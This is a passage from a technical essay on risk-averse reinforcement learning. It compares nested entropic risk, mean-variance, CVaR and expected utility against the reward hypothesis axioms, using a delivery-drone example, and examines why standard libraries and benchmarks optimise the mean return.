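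The alternative is to apply the risk measure afresh at every step with a constant λ:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Ent_λ(V(s′)) }.

This is nested risk, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single solution, which gives a policy that does not change over time. The equation goes back to Porteus in 1975, but Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues turned it into provably convergent Q-learning algorithms only recently, in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026). They describe these as the first such algorithms for discounted problems.

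Their example resembles the drone example. In the normal state, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral values are 0.826 for the safe action and 0.917 for the risky one, so a risk-neutral agent chooses the risky action. Under the nested equation, with their risk parameter at 0.1, the safe action has a value of 0 and the risky one −47.59.

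The usual Q-learning update would be biased here because the average over next states sits inside a logarithm, and the logarithm of one sample is not, on average, the logarithm of the mean. Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid this bias and prove that both converge. One keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the average and takes its logarithm afterwards. The other learns the exponentials directly, so the average is no longer inside a logarithm. Their convergence rate for the first algorithm assumes a simulator that can supply transitions from any state, and they have a rate for the second only in a simplified case with a single variable.

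One of their theorems wrongly equates the solution of the nested equation with the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. The two generally differ. If the drone chooses its route only after waiting ten steps, route A still scores higher under the nested equation with λ = −0.01, while route B scores higher when exponential utility is applied to the discounted return. A follow-up paper, *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats the nested solution as a "tractable surrogate" for the original objective, and only for certain decision processes. An engineer who wants constant caution may still find the algorithms useful, but she should know that they optimise a nested measure, whose value is not the entropic score of any total she could compute from a finished run.

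Other researchers are working out how much data the nested objective requires. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assume a simulator that the learner can query at will. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies learning from a fixed set of past data.

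### Variance and the need for memory

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a small example of an objective that no policy without memory can optimise. A coin pays the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the mean of the total minus c times the variance. There are four deterministic policies:

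| Choice after the coin | Total if coin pays 0 | Total if coin pays 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − c/4 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − c/4 |
| Same as the coin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − c |
| Opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing at random cannot beat the best of these. When c is above 2, the best policy is to pick the opposite of the coin, which always gives a total of 1. To follow it, the agent must remember what the coin paid, because the decision is otherwise the same in both cases. Without memory, its best policy at c = 4 is to take 1 every time, which scores 0.5 instead of 1. A risk-neutral agent always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so Bowling and colleagues conclude that no reward based only on the latest step would make picking the opposite of the coin its only optimal behaviour.

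The example is as much an argument against variance as against dynamic programming. Picking the opposite of the coin's payoff always gives a total of 1, while always taking 1 gives a total of 1 if the coin pays 0 and 2 if it pays 1. The "optimal" policy of picking the opposite is therefore never better and is worse half the time, because the agent gives up a point to make its total more predictable. The mean-variance objective violated monotonicity in the same way in one-step problems, and few operators would mind if an algorithm couldn't find such a policy. The conflict over CVaR in the drone example is more serious, because neither route does better than the other in every outcome and both preferences are reasonable.

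### How hard mean-variance problems are

Even if the agent has a memory, no method is likely to find the best mean-variance policy quickly in every case. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given decision process has a policy with a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. A fast general method for this problem would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

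The proof translates a puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle is whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 5, 8 can, since 3 + 5 = 8, but the list 3, 5, 9 cannot. For long lists of large numbers, no known method is fast in every case. In the corresponding decision process, a coin flip ends half of all runs immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent visits one state for each number on the list and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. For a policy to have zero variance, these runs must also end with 0, so the agent's gains must exactly cancel its losses. This is possible only if the list can be split into two groups with equal sums.

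After the coin flip, nothing in this process is random. The problem is hard only because the decisions are linked. Whether the agent should gain or lose 8 at the last state depends on all its earlier choices.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that restricting the policy to the current state and the time does not make the search easier. The problem stays hard even if all the numbers involved are small. If the agent may also use its running total of rewards, and these are whole numbers of moderate size, the trade-off between mean and variance can be approximated in reasonable time. For 100 flights with whole-number rewards between −100 and 100, for example, the running total has at most 20,001 possible values, which a computer can handle. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so an engineer's particular problem may be easier.

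Later work has therefore looked for methods that do well in practice. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start with a guess m at the mean return and penalise the return's squared distance from m instead of its variance. With m fixed, dynamic programming can solve the problem, provided the state includes the running total of rewards. The algorithm then sets m to the mean return of the policy it has found and repeats. In general this guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. In their experiments it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

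### How far this explains the field's habit

The Bellman equation largely explains why the early algorithms optimised the mean rather than variance or CVaR. It does not explain why they left out exponential utility, for which Howard and Matheson's equation was available two decades before Watkins and Dayan's 1992 paper on Q-learning. Borkar's exponential version of Q-learning followed ten years after that paper. The 2023 survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* lists theoretical work on the entropic measure from the 1970s onwards.

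Dynamic programming favours the expectation partly because of discounting. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes a discount factor, which preserves the simple equation for the mean but not the one for exponential utility. In 2026, Thoppe and colleagues presented what they say is the first discounted, risk-averse counterpart to Q-learning with a proof of convergence.

Exponentials are also hard to estimate from samples, because rare crashes on route B account for nearly all of the average at λ = −0.1. Marthe and colleagues derive an error bound for learned distributions. For exponential utility, the bound grows exponentially with the range of returns, while for CVaR at level α the corresponding factor is just 1/α.

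The mathematical argument is weaker still for current methods. Policy-gradient algorithms can improve any score they can estimate from complete runs, even if it has no Bellman equation. Algorithms based on neural networks do not use exact dynamic programming even for the mean. Some researchers already use CVaR and similar measures to choose actions in distributional reinforcement learning. Marthe and colleagues prove that such methods cannot guarantee the best policy for those measures, but also note that the methods learned faster and reached a higher expected return in some experiments.

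## Is maximising expected reward the right goal?

Convenience largely explains why the early algorithms maximised an average, but it doesn't show that designers should want to. The best-known argument that they should is the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. If that held without conditions, a risk-averse operator might need a better reward but would never need a different objective. Bowling and colleagues set out to find the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

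### The five axioms

Their argument starts from preferences instead of numbers. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as a morning's flights and how each one ended. The designer compares lotteries over histories. She prefers one policy to another if, beyond some run length, she always prefers its lottery. Four of the five axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

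Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Being indifferent means judging them equally good, which is different from having no opinion. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. The drone's operator may likewise be unable to say how many late parcels are as bad as one injured passer-by. Transitivity rules out cycles, where the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any risk measure satisfies both axioms because it gives every lottery a number, and numbers can always be ranked.

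Independence means that adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options never changes which one a person prefers. A backward pass also requires this mixing property. Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. For the drone, there must be some crash probability at which a gamble between 12 points and a crash is as good as a sure 10. Someone who believes that no number of parcels could justify any chance of a death rejects continuity. She would also have to ground the drone, since every flight carries some chance of a death.

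These four axioms imply that the designer ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function u over histories. A reward then exists in a trivial sense, namely the change in u after each step. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which the agent would then have to remember.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Write t·A for "event t happens, and then lottery A". For every event t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two mixtures:

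- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

In terms of utility, this says that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier event may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must shrink all such differences by the same factor, and it cannot reverse them. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t), which depends only on the latest event, and a discount γ(t) with

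u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. This has the form of the Bellman equation, except that the discount may differ from one event to the next.

Some sensible goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose an air-traffic rule requires the drone to fly out by one of two corridors, north or south, and return by the other. South is then the better return corridor if the drone flew out by the north, but the worse one if it flew out by the south, and no positive factor can produce that reversal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a theorem on cases of this kind: for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward based on the latest state ranks exactly those policies above all others. In the drone's case, the designer can easily fix the problem by adding the outbound corridor to the state.

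### Which axiom each kind of risk aversion breaks

Bowling and colleagues show that if the first four axioms hold and discounts are allowed to exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to the simpler rule that an earlier event never changes the ranking of what comes after it. The table applies this rule to the undiscounted total return.

| Objective | Independence | Continuity | Ranking unaffected by earlier rewards |
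|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | yes |
| Other curved utilities | yes | yes | no |
| Mean − c × variance | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR | no | yes | yes |
| VaR | no | no | yes |
| Worst case | no | no | yes |

An operator with a curved utility maximises her average utility, so she satisfies the first four axioms. But her ranking can change with earlier rewards, as it did for the operator whose client paid for at most 10 points a day. It can also change this way if her utility is logarithmic or quadratic.

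A variance penalty can violate independence, as CVaR did when the possibility of an easy job reversed the ranking of the two routes. With c = 0.0075, route A scores 10 and route B 9.95 once the delivery has come in. At the start of the day, when the easy job is still possible, a plan to fly B scores slightly higher than a plan to fly A (19.468 against 19.464). Limits on expected cost can also violate independence.

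Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in their coin example to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. If the state includes what the coin paid, some reward makes "pick the opposite" the best policy. But independence also fails, so even with this larger state, no reward can reproduce the way a variance penalty ranks lotteries in general.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues err in the other direction. They write that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives, and they cite the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so the two preferences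 together violate independence. The paradox shows that independence excludes some attitudes to risk, but independence still allows curved utilities, the oldest model of risk aversion.

Bowling and colleagues point out that independence implies a weaker principle, which they find much harder to reject: the best action after some history should not depend on pasts that never happened. An agent that maximises the day's CVaR violates this principle. At the depot, with the delivery in hand, its only reason to fly B is that an easy job might have come in that morning but didn't. An operator whose bonus depends on her worst days could defend this, and she could bind the agent to its morning plan. But it is a poor reason to risk a crash. On this point, expected utility describes what a careful operator wants better than CVaR does, even if CVaR is easier to explain to her.

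### Exponential utility as a reward

Exponential utility satisfies all the conditions in the table, so the theorem should supply a reward for it. Bowling and colleagues do not work the case out, but it takes two lines. Let R be the undiscounted total reward and take the utility u(R) = (exp(λR) − 1)/λ, which ranks lotteries in the same order as the entropic risk measure. If a reward r comes before a run with total R, the utility of the whole is

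u(r + R) = (exp(λr) exp(λR) − 1)/λ = (exp(λr) − 1)/λ + exp(λr) × u(R).

This has exactly the form in the theorem, with a new reward of (exp(λr) − 1)/λ and a discount of exp(λr). A risk-averse agent has λ below 0, so the discount stays between 0 and 1 as long as no reward is negative. At λ = −0.01, a delivery worth 10 points becomes a reward of 9.52 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.905, so the agent gains less from earning more points the more it has already earned.

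The drone's reward of −100 for crashing breaks the condition. It gives a discount of e, about 2.7, so everything after the crash would count nearly three times as much. This does no harm if the run ends there, because nothing follows the crash. In a run of fixed length, the designer can add 100 points to every step's reward, which makes all the rewards non-negative and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In an endless run with repeated losses, the product of these discounts can grow without limit.

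The derivation above lets the discount vary with the reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for a discount fixed in advance. If two reward functions share a fixed discount of at least 0.5 and their returns rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a straight-line function of the other. So no reward can express an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the return. This is the relevant result for an engineer with an off-the-shelf algorithm, because nearly all standard software also fixes the discount.

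Skalse and Abate mention an exception. If a problem is shaped like a tree, each final state reveals the whole history, so the designer can assign any utility to the final states. They think this matters little in practice, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another one.

The reward hypothesis therefore gives less support to risk-neutral agents than it may seem to. It concerns a reward that somebody has constructed from preferences, including preferences about risk. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the symbols of a language, because rewards have meaning only through the preferences they stand for. The theorem gives no reason to maximise the average of a quantity that a designer picked because it was easy to measure, such as profit or points.

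### Making the crash penalty larger

A one-flight drone run is a tree, so here the designer can build risk aversion into the reward. At λ = −0.01, the exponential utilities of route A, a successful flight on B and a crash are 9.5, 11.3 and −171.8. Rescaled so that the first two are 10 and 12 again, the crash is worth −192. For this choice, an exponential agent is therefore equivalent to a risk-neutral agent with a crash penalty of 192. Any penalty above 188 makes route A the better one, and many practitioners would say that it is enough to raise the penalty and leave the algorithm alone.

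The problem is often a misstated reward rather than the decision to maximise its expected value. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher. Under all nine, driving with the crash rate of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher than not driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The other eight were misstated and would need correcting whatever risk measure was used.

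Choosing the right size for a collision penalty is harder. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), designers of driving agents set these penalties by hand, and safety standards such as ISO 26262 do not define safety in a way that designers could turn into a reward. One proposal makes the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact.

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per crash but does not limit the number of crashes. With a penalty of L, the drone flies route B whenever the crash probability is below 2/(12 + L). That threshold is 1% for L = 188 and 0.2% for L = 1,000. If an urgent parcel raises the payment on route B from 12 to 30, the threshold at L = 188 rises to 9%. The higher threshold is correct if 188 is the full cost of a crash. But a designer who picked 188 to keep the drone off route B has to know the crash probability and the payment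 on every route, and must adjust the penalty whenever either changes.

A designer who sets the crash penalty to the true harm does not need to know the probability of a crash, but the agent still needs an estimate of it. An agent that learns from its own flights multiplies the penalty by the crash rate in those flights. If none of them crashed, the product is zero however large the penalty. At a true crash rate of 0.2%, 37% of samples of 500 flights contain no crash.

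Large penalties also make learning harder. Suppose L is 10,000 and the agent updates its policy after every batch of 64 flights on route B. In 53% of batches no drone crashes, and B looks better than A. In the rest, at least one drone crashes, and the batch average is −144 or lower. The policy therefore moves towards B in small steps and away from it in much larger ones.

If the penalty for a crash is large, the agent may also learn to do nothing. Suppose an untrained drone crashes on 5% of flights whatever its route, earns 12 points for each flight it completes, and scores 0 for staying in the depot. With a crash penalty of 100 points, a flight is worth 6.4 points on average, so the drone flies and improves. With a penalty of 1,000, a flight is worth −38.6 on average, so the drone learns to stay in the depot, which is correct at its current skill, but it never gets the practice it needs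 to improve. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes the same problem for cars and suggests starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Repetition and ruin

Another defence of the mean is that good and bad luck cancel out over many repetitions. Route B has a 74% chance of earning more in total than route A over 100 flights, and about a 99% chance over 1,000. Over 10,000 flights, it is almost certain to earn more. An operator who cares only about the total, and who can pay for every crash, has little reason to consider anything but the average. However, this argument assumes that the flights are independent, and a software fault that brings down the whole fleet on one day would violate that assumption. It also assumes that flights continue after a crash.

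Suppose they don't: the operator has one drone, and a crash ends the service. She has planned 100 flights. The hundredth flight on route B takes place only if the previous 99 went well, and the expected total is

10.88 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 690,

against 1,000 for route A. A risk-neutral agent that plans for the whole service therefore takes A, with no need for any risk measure. But it does not do so to the end. Each flight on B gains 0.88 points on average and puts 1% of the later earnings at stake, so B pays as soon as those earnings fall below 88 points. The best risk-neutral plan is to fly A 91 times and B on the last nine flights. It earns about 1,004 points in expectation, with a 9% chance of crashing before the service is over. The agent had been protecting its future earnings, and near the end it has few left to protect.

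Whether the agent considers the rest of the service depends on how the designer sets up the training. If every flight is a separate run and the simulator puts a new drone in the depot after each crash, the return never includes the lost deliveries. The agent then learns route B, although the real operator has no second drone. The designer can fix this by making each run as long as the service or by adding the lost earnings to the penalty. Discounting can also hide the loss. In a service with no planned end, the agent prefers B whenever γ is below about 0.9. Rojas and Lee (2025) note in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that researchers typically train and evaluate agents over a finite period, while a deployed agent may have to run indefinitely.

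Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a similar example to argue against expected return. A delivery robot earns about 89 points per trip on a direct route through a crowd and 80 on a safe detour, but each trip through the crowd carries a 1% chance that somebody destroys it. If the robot always takes the direct route, somebody will eventually destroy it, so its average reward over an endless run is zero. They call a reward process ergodic when the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs, and here the two averages differ.

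The example is an argument against looking only one trip ahead, because the expected total is already higher on the safe route for any service of 23 trips or more. The endless average has a different defect, which doesn't show in the example because the detour is perfectly safe. If the detour had a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction per trip, the endless average would be zero on both routes and so couldn't be used to choose between them, but the expected totals over a planned service would still differ.

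### A bet that multiplies

A stronger argument against maximising the mean comes from a gamble in economics, which the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann introduced in 2016 and Baumann and colleagues adapted. An agent starts with 100 points and, in each round, chooses what fraction of its points to stake on a fair coin toss. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%. The mean gain is 5% of the stake, so an agent that maximises expected points stakes everything in every round. After two rounds it has 225, 90, 90 or 36 points with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes leave the agent with fewer points than it started with.

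The gap widens with time. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 13,000 points and the median is about half a point. The median falls because one head and one tail multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Only 14% of agents are ahead of where they started. Unlike the drone's flights, these bets do not average out when repeated, because each one multiplies what the earlier ones left. Planning further ahead does not help either, because a run never ends in a crash.

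Baumann and colleagues report that proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, also learned a losing strategy in this game, though a less extreme one than staking everything. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step over an endless run, would not solve the problem, because it still takes an expectation before comparing policies.

There are several remedies. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes a program that learns from data how to transform the running total of rewards so that its step-by-step changes become ergodic, then trains an ordinary agent on those changes. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective, with a weight that the designer chooses. Another method has the agent face the same choice many times within one training run,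 so that its training includes the effects of compounding. All of them beat the standard agent on the coin game. Researchers have tried them only on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, and nobody has a good measure of how far from ergodic the usual benchmarks are.

An economist would reply that expected utility dealt with this long ago, since in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging a utility instead of money. Maximising the long-run growth rate in this game is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the final total. The best stake under the logarithm is a quarter of the total, which gives a median of about 186 points after 100 rounds. Because the rewards here multiply instead of adding up, the logarithm satisfies the fifth axiom, which it did not do for the drone. If the designer rewards each round with the logarithm of the factor by which the total changed, the rewards sum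 to the logarithm of the overall growth factor. An ordinary risk-neutral algorithm can then learn the right stake, so the problem with the original game was its reward.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Modern expected utility theory accepts any utility function that fits the decision-maker's preferences, whereas Peters and his colleagues derive one from how the rewards accumulate. This helps a designer who knows how her system works but not what her utility function is. Even so, growth is not the right goal for everyone. If 1,000 agents played the game, staking all their points every round and then sharing the results equally, the group's total would grow by nearly 5% a round. The owner of a large fleet with a common budget is in that position, unlike the owner of a single drone.

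## Why practice stays with the mean: data, benchmarks and simulators

The algorithms in the standard software libraries still maximise the mean return, although neither the Bellman equation nor the reward hypothesis requires this.

### What the standard libraries optimise

The *RL Algorithms* page of Stable Baselines3, a widely used library, lists 17 algorithms, some from companion projects. The table groups them by objective and adds C51, which other libraries provide.

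| Algorithms | What training improves |
|---|---|
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | An estimate of each action's expected return; the agent picks the highest |
| A2C, TRPO, PPO, Maskable PPO, RecurrentPPO | The policy's expected return, by gradient steps |
| DDPG, TD3 | Expected return, for continuous actions such as steering angles |
| SAC and its variants CrossQ, DroQ, SAC-N, SimBa | Expected return plus a bonus for acting randomly |
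| ARS | Expected return, by trying small random changes to the policy |
| C51, QR-DQN | An estimate of the whole return distribution; the agent picks the action with the highest mean |
| TQC | An estimate of the whole distribution; the policy maximises its mean plus SAC's bonus |
| HER | No objective of its own; it relabels failed runs as successes at a different goal, for another algorithm to learn from |

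None of these algorithms is designed to optimise a risk measure other than the mean. SAC is no exception, although its objective includes a bonus for variety. With a bonus weight of 1, that objective is highest when the drone flies route B on 71% of flights and route A on the rest. The drone flies A because of the bonus, not because A is safe.

TD3 and SAC train on the lower of two value estimates, and TQC drops the highest part of its learned return distribution. Both techniques are meant to counter Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Of the three algorithms, TQC comes closest to being risk-averse, because in a noisy environment some of the high values it drops are returns the agent could actually get with good luck, not estimation errors.

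C51 learns a probability for each of 51 fixed return values. The code in GenRL's *Categorical Deep Q-Networks* multiplies each value by its probability, sums the results to get the mean, and picks the action with the highest mean. CleanRL's *Categorical DQN (C51)* logs this mean as the Q-value. In RLlib, part of the Ray project, DQN learns a distribution only if the user changes a setting.

QR-DQN learns a set of quantiles, which SB3 Contrib's *QR-DQN* page describes as modelling the distribution of returns instead of predicting the mean. However, SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.qrdqn.qrdqn* averages the quantiles before selecting the best next action.

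This averaging can make an agent less cautious than a risk-neutral one. The documentation's example uses 50 quantiles, the lowest at the 1% level. The redesigned drone crashes on only 0.5% of flights, at −212 points each, so its crashes fall below that level. A fully trained network would therefore estimate the mean of route B at about 11.98, when the true mean is 10.88.

An engineer could make QR-DQN average only its lowest quantiles by changing a line or two of code. But Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that an agent can fail to converge if it chooses every action by the risk of its learned return distribution, because no Bellman equation supports this procedure.

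"Most" is therefore a fair description of the software, but it is harder to check for research papers. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues searched for work on safe or risk-sensitive reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022. They found 418 papers and kept 72 that proposed or extended a method and tested it. The field is active, but they did not count all reinforcement learning papers, so their figures can't be used to calculate what share of them address risk.

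### The cost in data

A standard CVaR policy-gradient method collects a batch of runs, keeps the worst fraction α and adjusts the policy to improve those. With α = 5%, it learns from one run in twenty.

Suppose the drone makes a batch of 100 flights on route B. With probability 0.37, none crashes, so the worst five flights all return 12 and B looks better than A. A batch with one crash is equally likely and gives a CVaR of −10.4, the true value. A batch with two crashes gives −32.8. The estimated mean varies much less, from 12 with no crashes to 10.88 with one and 9.76 with two.

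The estimated mean can also rank the routes wrongly, because two or more crashes occur in 26% of batches and push B's estimate below 10, making A look better. With batches of 400 flights, the mean ranks the routes wrongly in 5% of cases and CVaR in only 1.8%. The CVaR estimate is noisier, but the routes differ by 20.4 points on CVaR and by only 0.88 on the mean. A tail measure therefore does not always need more data than the mean to choose between two policies.

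General guarantees must also cover less favourable problems. Theorists usually state them as bounds on regret, the total amount by which an agent's policies fall short of the best policy over K runs. Wang, Liang and colleagues show that, for a broad class of risk measures, regret is at most a constant times the regret of a risk-neutral algorithm. The constant is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR, which is 20 when α is 5%. Because these bounds grow with the square root of K, guaranteeing the same average error takes 400 times as many runs when the constant is 20.

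That bound is looser than necessary for CVaR, and the same paper proves a tighter one. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies agents that learn rewards from human comparisons between runs. Its regret bound grows with √(K/α), so guaranteeing the same average regret takes 20 times as many runs at α = 5% as at α = 1, as one would expect if only one run in twenty counts. Wrong comparisons add a penalty proportional to 1/α, because CVaR at 5% can give a single bad run up to 20 times its ordinary weight.

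Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse learning from a fixed dataset, with rewards between 0 and 1, in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. The constant in their analysis is again 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR, but for the entropic measure, which corresponds to exponential utility, it is exp(|λ|H) over H steps. Over 100 steps, that is about 2.7 at λ = −0.01 and about 22,000 at λ = −0.1.

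### Blindness to success

A CVaR agent can also fail to learn from its own good runs. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. This path has the higher mean return, but a longer path around the zone has the higher CVaR at 5%.

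Each agent trained for 250 updates with a batch of 400 runs per update, and the standard CVaR method used only the worst 20 runs of each batch. The agent took the long path in up to half the runs of a batch, but none of those runs was among the worst 20. In most batches, the worst 20 runs had reached neither the guard nor the target, so all of them returned −32. The update weights each run by how far its return lies below the 5% quantile. In those batches, all 20 returns equalled the quantile, so every weight was zero and the policy did not change.

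An untrained drone could get stuck in the same way. If it crashes on 25% of its flights, its CVaR at 5% is −100, and it is still −100 after practice has cut the crash rate to 10%. Over the same period, its mean on route B rises from −16 to 0.8, so the improvement shows up in a risk-neutral objective.

Larger batches do not help. Suppose a fraction β of runs tie for the lowest return, and β is greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most

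n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With β = 25%, α = 5% and N = 400, that is below one in ten million even over a million updates. The proof depends on exact ties. A designer could break them by scoring failed runs on how far they got, but that changes the reward.

The paper's remedy has two parts. During training, α falls gradually from 100% to 5% over the first 80% of the updates, while a sampler makes guards that impose large penalties more frequent. The agent found the long path only when both were used. Lowering α gradually without the sampler led to the short path, and with the sampler alone, the agent still failed to learn from its successful episodes.

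The team also tested a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader, with α at 1%. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. The combined method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with these baselines. An engineer who tried only the standard CVaR method would have had good reason to go back to optimizing the mean, even if she cared only about the tail.

### Benchmarks, scores and resets

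The usual test problems give researchers little reason to accept these drawbacks. Luo (2024) observes in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* that the most studied domains, such as Atari video games, Go and the fine-tuning of ChatGPT, are deterministic or contain little randomness. If neither the environment nor the policy is random, the return is a single number, and the mean, CVaR and the entropic measure all equal it. Such a benchmark cannot show any benefit from risk aversion. To test risk aversion, Luo modified standard tasks. In one version of a lunar-landing game, landing on the right half of the ground brings an extra, noisy reward, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left.

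In Go, the return has only two values, one for a win and one for a loss. A policy that wins more often has a higher mean, and it scores no lower on any of the monotone measures discussed earlier. A risk-averse player therefore has no reason to play differently. Training on CVaR at 5% would only make learning harder, because a player who loses 5% of games would score no better than one who loses them all.

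Standard tools also report averages. Stable Baselines3 logs the mean reward per run, which SB3 Contrib's QR-DQN calculates over the last 100 runs by default. For a drone that always flew route B, that mean would be 12 about 37% of the time, as if the route were perfectly safe.

Leaderboards that rank algorithms by mean score probably discourage work on tail measures, since an algorithm that trades some of its mean score for better tail results ranks lower. This is an inference from how such rankings work. The logging defaults show what engineers see during training, but not why they chose their objective.

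Failure in a simulator has few lasting consequences. If an agent trains on single flights, its return leaves out the later deliveries that a crash would prevent, as in the earlier case of the operator with one drone. The QR-DQN code leaves out such losses because it sets the value of everything after the end of a run to zero. But in a game that awards points until the player dies, an early death loses points within the run, so even a risk-neutral agent learns to be careful.

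Losing a game also has no consequences outside the game, so its designers may have no reason to care about more than the average score. Researchers plausibly carried the habit of looking only at the average over from games to physical machines, but this too is inference.

Simulators, where failures do no real harm, can also help risk-averse training. The sampler in Greenberg and colleagues' method makes dangerous conditions more common, which is easy in a simulator. On a real road, an engineer could do little more than choose when and where to drive. Wang, Lyu and colleagues note that most risk-sensitive methods assume the agent can keep interacting with its environment, which is a serious drawback in the applications that call for caution. They describe their algorithms for fixed datasets as the first with performance guarantees for a general class of risk measures.

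### One algorithm per risk measure

Bisi (2022), in *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an engineering reason for staying with the mean. Researchers have designed most risk-averse algorithms for a single risk measure, and most of these algorithms do not easily extend to another. They also do not automatically benefit from advances in risk-neutral methods, because someone has to adapt each advance to each measure, if that is possible. An engineer who wants to combine CVaR with a new version of PPO may have to work out the mathematics herself.

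Both Bisi and Wang, Liang and colleagues respond by converting risk-averse problems into risk-neutral ones. The latter treat any measure of the form

max over z of { z + E[u(G − z)] },

where u is a concave utility function that never decreases. These measures are called optimised certainty equivalents. CVaR is the case u(t) = −(1/α) × max(−t, 0), and the entropic measure also has this form.

For a fixed z, the agent only has to maximise an expected utility. It adds z to its state as a budget and subtracts each original reward as it arrives. Its training reward is zero until the end of the run, when it is u(G − z). Any risk-neutral algorithm that can handle the larger state can work on this problem, and an outer search finds the best z. An engineer can change the state and reward in the simulator and leave the learning algorithm as it is.

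This search finds the plan that backward passes with CVaR missed in the earlier example, where the drone has a 95% chance of an easy job worth 20 points. At z = 10, flying A on delivery days scores 10 and flying B scores 8.9. At z = 12, A still scores 10 but B scores 10.88. No other z gives a higher score, so the search selects B.

The search matters because a wrong z can lead the agent to choose the wrong route. When the drone makes a single delivery, route A is better by CVaR at 5%. A risk-neutral agent chooses A with z fixed at 10, but B with z fixed at 12. In a related objection to the reward hypothesis, Bisi argues that even if a suitable reward exists, finding it may require solving the risk-averse problem first.

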